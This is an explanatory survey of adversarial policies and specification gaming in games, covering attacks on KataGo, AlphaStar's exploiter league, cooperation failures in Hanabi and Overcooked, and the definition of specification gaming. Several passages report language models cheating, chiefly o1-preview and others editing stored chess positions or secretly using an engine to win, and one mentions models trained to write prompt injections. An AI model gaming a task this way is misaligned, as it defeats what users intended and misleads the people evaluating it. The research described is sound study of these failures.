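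In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finishing line while another humanoid tries to block it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out how this worked, the researchers replaced what the runner saw of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The adversary's wins therefore depended on the runner seeing it. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games. The adversary had learned particular postures that disrupted the runner's control of its own body.

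The attack did not always work so well. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, against 24 for humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. But four-legged robots are also steadier, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

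Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. A runner trained against the adversary alone forgot how to play the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both did better. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, a different method from before. This is mildly encouraging, because they had to interfere physically.

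### The cyclic attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from poor general ability. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that looks ahead. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

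The adversary trained by playing against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network on chosen positions but not access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, though whether this counts as a real win is disputed. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic attack.

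In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

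| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. Training the adversary also took a fair amount of computing power, about 14 per cent of what was used to train KataGo.

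The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, these results form a cycle, at a level of skill where there should be few cycles according to the argument about transitivity.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These rates are low, but notable because amateurs can beat the adversary. People have applied its method much more successfully. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games, then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. *There are (probably)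 no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the attack, tells players not to worry if the race to capture looks lost, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending its ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works when connected stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the loop. The activity diverged sharply in a few channels of one layer, and training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels.

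### Three defences, and what came after

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small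 neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. They trained a new Go program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
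| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. This weakness was new, but most successful attacks were variants of the ring. The variants differ in the size and placement of the groups, which hardly matters to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle each variant without learning what they had in common.

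The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports a 27 per cent win rate for the first attack in the table when the victim's search rises to 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. Its training used less than 5 per cent of the victim's training compute, but its progress had already levelled off.

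The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays opponents that match its strength and reasoning may stop exploring. They did not test this by training a strong Go program another way. They propose training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, which would require finding attacks with less computing power. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. Another proposal is to let the victim keep learning while it plays, although other players can steer an agent that is still learning.

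In March 2026, the KataGo project released a stronger network, trained mostly on its public data with a new optimiser. The win rates above are for older networks and may not apply to it. A good record against the old adversaries wouldn't prove much either, because the defended programs also had one. A more informative test would be to train a new adversary against the new network.

### Crashing the opponent's program

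An opponent can also lose because of a flaw in its software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a 1997 competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One student's program used an evolved neural network that could request moves very far from the other pieces. The network evolved to make such a move immediately, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their internal map of the board to include the distant piece, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

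Exploitability measures how well a policy chooses moves, so neither it nor any other test of an agent's strategy will reveal this kind of weakness. A perfect policy would still have lost if the program around it crashed. The winning network had also learned nothing useful about five in a row, and would have had no advantage against a program that stored only the occupied squares.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attack even further from ordinary play, in which an adversary removes some of the actions available to an agent trained by self-play. In variants of a small poker game, removing actions the adversary chose did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Further training did not help the victims recover. No player could remove actions through legal moves, so the result is better evidence of how fragile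 the policies are than of what an opponent in the game could gain.

### Exploiters on the training team

If an adversary can find weaknesses that self-play misses, designers can include adversaries in training. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, was trained this way on a large scale. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of three kinds of agent that learn together and regularly add frozen copies of themselves to a pool of opponents.

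- Main agents are the ones the designers want to keep. They play against themselves, past members of the league, and opponents they have forgotten how to beat.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once they beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or run out of time, they add a copy to the league and start again from a network that imitates human players.
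- League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat. They sometimes start again too.

Three of the twelve agents in training were main agents, and the other nine were exploiters. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. A trick that beats a main agent but fails against everyone else still exposes a weakness for the main agent to correct.

A main agent picks each past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. If p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the hardest opponent about 71 per cent of the time and the easiest about 1 per cent. If it picked opponents evenly, a rare but very effective exploit could have little influence on training.

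In a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's races, agents trained by plain self-play earned high ratings, but their win rate against the past opponent they did worst against averaged 46 per cent. Methods that kept old opponents in training reached about 70 per cent. To measure exploitability, the researchers compared leagues, letting each side choose its best mixture of players. A league of main agents alone scored 6 per cent. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35 per cent, and including both kinds of exploiter raised it to 62 per cent.

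These gains are large, but they are relative to other leagues and do not limit how often a newly trained adversary could win. In the full league, the main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that exploiters were restarted before they had time to find the remaining weaknesses. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players in anonymous online games, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that those games did not directly test how it would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

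Exploiters need a different design in cooperative games. An adversary that earns reward when its partner scores badly can refuse to play, which reveals nothing about the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) prevents this self-sabotage and still finds weaknesses. A policy that earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with one of these adversaries, apparently because it relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

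### Language models as opponents

Some language models have the same weakness as the rock-heavy player. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. When the prizes are unequal, the best mixture is not half and half, but a predictable player still loses. An opponent chose its moves using half of each model's answers and then played against the other half. It earned between 15.9 per cent (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56.2 per cent (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gains fell to between −1.5 and 13.7 per cent, so much of the weakness seems to come from difficulty making random choices unaided. The author defined this analysis after reading the answers, so the exact figures are less reliable.

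A model can also learn to exploit another by trial and error. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on a negotiation game against a much larger, frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B. The small model's reward rose steadily while the large model's fell, and the result was similar with GPT-5 nano as the opponent. Both opponents ran with low reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with more reasoning. A new agent trained the same way failed to exploit agents that had learned a policy like tit for tat, which returns cooperation for cooperation. It learned to cooperate instead, which is the best response to such a policy.

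*GPT-Red* (2026) applies training with exploiters to security. An attacking model learns to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that another model will read, while the defending models learn to resist them. Defenders that trained with a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced frozen attackers. Preliminary experiments used a single defender, but the full system trains the attacker against a varied set.

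A designer may also want an agent that exploits weak opponents. Against the rock-heavy player, the unexploitable policy of choosing each move a third of the time averages 0 a round, while always playing paper averages 0.25 but risks losing 1. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tries to combine robustness with exploitation in poker. Its agent trains against a league for robustness, against hand-written weak players to learn to exploit common mistakes, and against its own past versions for variety. The method assumes that the weak players never adapt. If they did, an agent that had moved away from equilibrium to exploit them could itself become exploitable.

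## When exploiting an opponent counts as specification gaming

In a zero-sum game, it is hard to say when exploiting an opponent's weaknesses becomes a way around the task, because exploiting them is part of the task. The designer tells the agent to win, and players usually win because their opponents make mistakes. A poker player who bluffs more after noticing that an opponent folds too often is playing well. But Baker and colleagues treated box surfing as an unwanted exploit, even though it also earned reward by beating the other side.

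*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over. The definition depends on the outcome the designer intended, which is obvious here but less obvious when the instruction is to win a game. The designer may want the win itself, a win by certain means, or the skill that winning usually demonstrates.

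### Rules, intentions and what winning stands for

One view is that any strategy the rules allow is legitimate play. The rules are public and fixed in advance, and an agent has no access to wishes its designer never expressed. Human competitors also study their rivals' habits, which isn't considered cheating. Krakovna and colleagues accept a version of this view for research on learning algorithms. When researchers use Atari games to compare algorithms, they want to know which can maximise a given score, so an agent that does this through a loophole still succeeds.

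It can be hard to decide what the rules are. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that a game combines a goal with rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole has not won, because winning a game requires playing it by its rules. Cheating therefore depends on a difference between what players can do and what the rules allow. Many simulators have no such difference, because the program carries out whatever action the agent chooses and there is no separate list of permitted results. Box surfing was legal if the code is the rulebook; otherwise, someone has to decide which features of the code the designers meant as rules.

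On a second view, whether an exploit counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues define the term this way. The best argument for this view is that no rulebook is complete. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on hard assignments that offer a chance to cheat. They point out that people judge fraud and plagiarism by implied expectations, and that an interviewer can expect a candidate's own work without listing every forbidden act.

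But designers can intend an outcome without expecting it. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with Move 37, which proved pivotal. Its designers had not planned the move, but it was the kind of play they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and admit they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

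On the remaining view, whether exploiting an opponent counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer meant winning to be a proxy for. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and for a competing agent that environment includes its opponents. A designer who wants a strong Go player but rewards wins against one frozen program has therefore misspecified the task, even if there is nothing wrong with the rules of Go or the way wins are counted.

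The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 999 of 1,000 games against a frozen KataGo that played without search, but it lost to amateurs. Suppose the intended objective is the average win rate against KataGo and an amateur, and the proxy is the win rate against KataGo alone. A copy of KataGo would win about 50 per cent of its games against KataGo and, we assume, every game against the amateur, for an average of 75 per cent. If the adversary always loses to the amateur, its average is about 50 per cent. Replacing the copy with the adversary raises the proxy from about 50 to 99.9 per cent and lowers the intended objective from 75 to about 50 per cent, so the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But Wang and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses in KataGo, so beating it was their intended objective and the adversary was not reward hacking.

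This view explains why people disagree about whether a given behaviour counts as specification gaming, but it makes the answer depend on the designers' purpose, which they may never have stated. They may also have had several purposes.

### The Go program that passed too soon

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them from the board. If they disagree, they play on. Go programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which don't require agreement. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board, dead or not, and for every empty point in a region that touches only their own stones. If White surrounds a region with 200 empty points and one black stone inside it, neither player scores those empty points.

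The first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes an adversary that exploits this rule. It claims a small corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with most of KataGo's territory worth nothing. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

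Go players objected that KataGo had won these games, because any two people would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. Some said the researchers had changed the rules, since KataGo had trained under a modified version of Tromp-Taylor that does not require players to capture stones inside secure territory. Others defended the early pass, saying that people use KataGo for practice and analysis and don't want to sit through the capture of obviously dead stones. On this reading, KataGo did what its users wanted, and the adversary won on a technicality.

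The researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input and has trained under several rule sets. The exception for secure territory applies only where the surrounding stones are safe even if their owner always passes. KataGo's stones in the published games did not meet that condition, so it would have lost under the modified rules too. The researchers had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass more readily. When KataGo searches further ahead, its search finds that passing loses and it plays on, which would make no sense if it were following different rules. Some critics withdrew the objection about the rules after seeing this evidence.

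However, the attack works only when KataGo does little search. The first version of the paper reports that the adversary, using 4,096 visits per move, won 54 per cent of games when KataGo used 64, but did poorly once KataGo used 128 or more. KataGo's creator reportedly could not reproduce the losing passes with even a little search. FAR AI's later account, *Pass attack*, puts the limit at about 8 visits, where the adversary won 87.8 per cent of games. People rarely run KataGo with so little search.

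The objection about KataGo's users is harder to dismiss, because Tromp-Taylor scoring is a proxy. Programs use it because a computer can apply it without negotiation. The adversary steers the game into positions where this scoring gives a different result from human judgement.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test environment a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. The problem is one of specification if the reward differs from that function, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still behaves badly. The disputed games show a lack of robustness in KataGo if they are judged by the scoring rule, but if they are judged by human conventions, KataGo won them and the adversary's reward was misspecified.

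When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while further moves could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games, which confirmed that it had been winning through passing. The repair raised average game length from 95 to 421 moves, about twice that of a professional game, and it depends on hand-written knowledge of Go. The adversary had learned little about Go in general. In FAR AI's *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beats it by more than 250 points with either colour.

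The scoring objection does not apply to the later cyclic attack, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones. The cyclic attack has also been harder to defend against than the passing attack, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*.

### Language models that altered a chess game

Wang and colleagues note that the passing trick would not work in chess, where checkmate decides the result. In the best-known chess case, language models changed the stored position of the pieces. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had asked these models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human. The models played Black and had a scratchpad for reasoning. They entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the game's files.

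The researchers ran hundreds of trials per model between 10 January and 13 February 2025, according to TIME, which reported the study before its release. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. These were the only two of the seven models that tried without hints from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after prompting, while o1 and o3-mini did not hack.

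While losing one game, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and the engine resigned. Other attempts used Stockfish itself to choose moves, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that the rates were approximate because companies change their models without notice. o1-preview hacked more often in early tests, but its rate later dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and the team excluded the early results. R1's service was unstable during the study, which limited how long the model could reason. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a rate of 88 per cent for o3, a later model, from Palisade's work.

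Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that people questioned the conclusions almost immediately. One objection was that nobody had told the models to leave the files alone. A programmer who wants to see how Stockfish behaves in a losing position might edit the same file, and nobody would call that hacking. The critics argued that "hacking" implies broken security and a disregard for clear wishes, and that neither was present.

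Whether this counts as specification gaming depends more on what an ordinary user would mean by the same instruction than on what the researchers intended, because the researchers set an almost impossible task and left the files open to see what the models would do. An ordinary user would probably want a game of chess, but the critics are right that the prompt left some doubt.

Later tests suggest that making clear what the prompt allows can greatly reduce cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated a newer chess test by Dean Valentine (2026), whose prompt asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. They thought the prompt left it unclear whether agents were allowed to get help from an engine. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players".

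The expectation is even clearer in CheatBench's board games. The agent starts a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against another model, and it can find a link to an engine that it isn't supposed to use. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to use the engine in 0 per cent of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25 per cent, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 100 per cent. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain all the cheating. The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 tried to use the engine in 50 per cent of games with its maker's software and in 94 per cent with a general-purpose alternative.

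*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games. In two-player games, how the prompt described the opponent had little effect on how often models hacked. Instructions to obey the law reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and harder tasks generally increased it. In Phan and colleagues' chess test, asking for a demonstration of ability may therefore have mattered more than replacing algorithms with players. They made both changes in the same sentence, so their result does not show which mattered more.

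Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, used a simpler test: models only had to state what they would do in a hopeless game of tic-tac-toe. The opponent holds the centre and two corners, so it threatens to complete two diagonals and the model can block only one. Across six prompts, o3-mini chose to edit the game's files in 37.1 per cent of answers, R1 in 27.5 per cent and o1 in 17.5 per cent.

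These averages combine very different results from different prompts. When the prompt only told the models to win, o3-mini chose to edit a file in 6 per cent of answers and the other two never did. When the prompt described an agent that always finds "a creative way to win", the average across models was 77.3 per cent. The prompt listed editing files as an available action, so these answers probably did not break any rule or go against the instruction. When the prompt told the models never to consider a losing move, each model chose to quit the game in more than half its answers. Malmqvist suggests that quitting can also count as specification gaming.

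### Testing the disputed cases

Four questions help to separate good play from specification gaming.

- Does the exploit act on the opponent's choices or on the machinery of the game? A bluff works only if the opponent responds to it badly. Altering the stored position can defeat an opponent that has chosen every move perfectly.
- Does it survive a change of opponent? Wang and colleagues treat the cycle between the adversary, KataGo and amateurs as a sign that the adversary exploits a specific weakness. A program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would not produce this cycle, and they would hesitate to call it an attack.
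- Would the designer patch the environment or retrain the opponent? *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a related test for language models: a response counts as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once the loophole is removed.
- Does it lower performance on the intended objective?

The table applies these questions to cases from this and earlier sections. The answers are judgements, and some depend on what the designer wanted.

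| Case | What it acts on | Works against other opponents? | Natural repair | Harms the intended objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing in poker | Opponent's choices | Yes, at the right frequency | Retrain the opponent | No |
| Box surfing | Physics simulator | Yes, if a ramp and a box are within reach | Patch the simulator | Yes, if the agents should use tools realistically |
| Trapping the seekers | Preparation rule | Yes, if the seekers are frozen | Change the rule | Yes for large forts, no for safe food |
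| Cyclic Go attack | Opponent's choices | Sometimes | Retrain the opponent | Yes for general strength, no for finding weaknesses |
| Memory exhaustion | Opponent's software | Only if they store the board in the same way | Patch the opponent's program or limit the board | Yes, if the program should learn five in a row |
| Passing attack | Opponent's choices and the scoring rule | Rarely | Disputed | Yes for general strength, no for finding weaknesses |
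| Altered chess game | Stored game position | Yes | Restrict access to the files | Yes, if winning should demonstrate chess skill |

Testing an agent against different opponents helps show whether it has specialised in one opponent's weaknesses, though even that may be legitimate. It does not separate skill from cheating, because a strong strategy and a simulator bug both work against many opponents.

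A strategy that fails against a different opponent isn't necessarily specification gaming. Suppose a poker player bets an amount equal to the pot. An opponent who calls wins twice the pot if the bet is a bluff and loses the amount of the pot if it isn't, so calling breaks even when exactly a third of the bets are bluffs. At that rate, an opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. A player who bluffs more often earns extra against opponents who fold too much, but loses to those who call. The extra bluffs are ordinary poker even though they fail when the opponent changes.

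The distant move that crashed rival programs by exhausting their memory was legal, but it acted on the opponent's software rather than the environment's. Whether to patch the environment or the opponent depends on whether the competition was meant to test programming as well as strategy.

People also disagree about what should be fixed to stop the passing attack. Wang and colleagues changed when KataGo may pass, which treats the fault as KataGo's, while many of their critics would have changed the game's scoring. Removing a suspected loophole and testing again can't settle this, because someone must first decide what counts as a loophole. For example, bluffing would stop working if players could see each other's cards, but hidden cards are an essential part of poker.

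Trapping the seekers looks like specification gaming, since it relies on a rule of the game and would work against any frozen team, but it harms the intended objective only if the designers wanted large forts. The cyclic attack, by contrast, looks like fair play, because the adversary makes only legal moves and wins because KataGo defends badly, but the result is a clear failure for anyone who wanted a strong Go player.

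The effect on the intended objective should therefore carry the most weight, but it is also the hardest to measure, because designers have to say what they want before training and then test for it separately. A competing agent needs tests against opponents it did not train with, and in an environment without the suspected flaw. In such tests, the passing adversary won only about 20 per cent of games against an earlier, weaker version of KataGo by the end of its training, and it won none against the version that could not pass early.

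## Partners that learn private conventions, and partners that stop contributing

Agents that share a reward have no reason to trap or trip each other, but their team score can still mislead the designers. Each agent adapts to its partner's habits during training. A pair may score well through conventions that no other agent knows, or one agent may do all the work while the other collects the same reward.

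### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first problem with a game for two players who can't communicate. Each pulls one of ten levers. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9, and the players get the reward only if they both pull the same lever.

Self-play settles on one of the 1.0 levers, and the pair then earns 1.0 every time. The choice among the nine is arbitrary, so a second training run will probably settle on a different one. If we pair one player from each run, they choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected reward is about 0.11. If both runs had settled on the 0.9 lever, this pair would have earned 0.9 every time. A method that maximises the self-play score will never choose that lever, even though it is the only one that stands out.

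This doesn't matter if the designer only wants the two agents to play with each other. But if the designer wants each agent to play well with an unfamiliar partner trained in the same way, the self-play score is a proxy, and it is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Switching from the 0.9 lever to a 1.0 lever raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1.0 but lowers the expected score with the unfamiliar partner from 0.9 to 0.11.

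Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, removes the benefit of arbitrary choices during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the return of the two players' policies together. Other-play maximises

E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

the average return when a random symmetry φ relabels the partner's policy. Suppose both players always pull the same 1.0 lever. After relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair averages 0.11. No symmetry can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same, so a pair that agrees on it still averages 0.9. In tests with 30 random seeds, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with partners from other runs, while self-play agents did not.

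### Hanabi and the cross-play test

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players lay down cards of five colours in order, for at most 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can use a turn to give a hint about a card's colour or rank. Conventions make hints more useful. One agent trained by self-play hinted at the fifth colour to mean that its partner should discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

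Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. They then paired agents from different runs, a test they call cross-play. Their baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some versions also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
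|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they give no hint of which agents can play with a stranger.

Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human players, but its result depends on how much the training runs differ. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. With 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 for the best other-play agent. The players lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games with the self-play agent and in 45 per cent with the other-play agent. Coordination between nearly identical runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how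 robust coordination methods are to details of their implementation.

Other-play also needs someone to specify the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues used the fact that swapping Hanabi's colours leaves the game unchanged. Using this symmetry rules out conventions that give each colour its own meaning, but agents can still learn conventions that treat all colours alike. One other-play agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", and it was the worst partner in its group.

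Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, propose a method that doesn't require finding a game's symmetries, which is computationally hard. In k-level reasoning, a level-1 agent learns to play with a partner that acts at random, a level-2 agent learns to play with the level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried this with five levels and got a cross-play score of only 2.04 in Hanabi. They concluded that it was bound to fail in the lever game too. With a random partner, a 1.0 lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so the level-1 agent picks one of the nine better levers arbitrarily. Cui and colleagues nevertheless obtained competitive cross-play scores in Hanabi by training all the levels at the same time.

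### Cooking with people

Self-play has produced agents that beat people at Go, but it produces poor partners. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a zero-sum game, a human mistake helps the agent. In their example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects to earn 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes one.

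Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a population that regularly replaced its worst members with altered copies of its best. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used the recordings to train two models that imitate human play. They kept one model for testing and trained a further set of agents to cook with the other.

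The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the test model as a partner, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people, while agents that had trained with a human model did much better. In one kitchen, self-play agents had learned to use only one of two pots, and they stood waiting for soup from that pot while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

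The gap was smaller in a study with 60 people. Agents that had trained with the human model did better than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. If so, the team score partly hides the agents' faults, because it also rises when the person adapts to the agent.

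The human data may have helped for some reason other than being human. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so its partners also practise in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, since the population agents were supposed to be more robust and still failed. But a population can contain many agents with similar habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to follow different conventions. In a 25-person study using the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat people's average score with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

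Training partners with different conventions may still share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that all tried to maximise the score. When its human partner preferred to cook with tomatoes, the agent ignored this and added onions, producing mixed soups that matched no order. The paper recommends that the training pool include partners whose preferences lower their reward.

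### Codes that only the partners can read

Agents that talk to each other can develop private conventions in language. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built bots that negotiate in English over books, hats and balls. Each bot values the items differently, but their total value is 10 points for each. A bot earns the value of the items it gets, or nothing if there is no deal. The proxy is the score in simulated negotiations, while the intended objective is to negotiate well with people in ordinary English. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues and then practised with each other. When both kept learning, they diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this in one sentence, with no examples or measurements, but the cause is clear because the reward depended only on the final deal.

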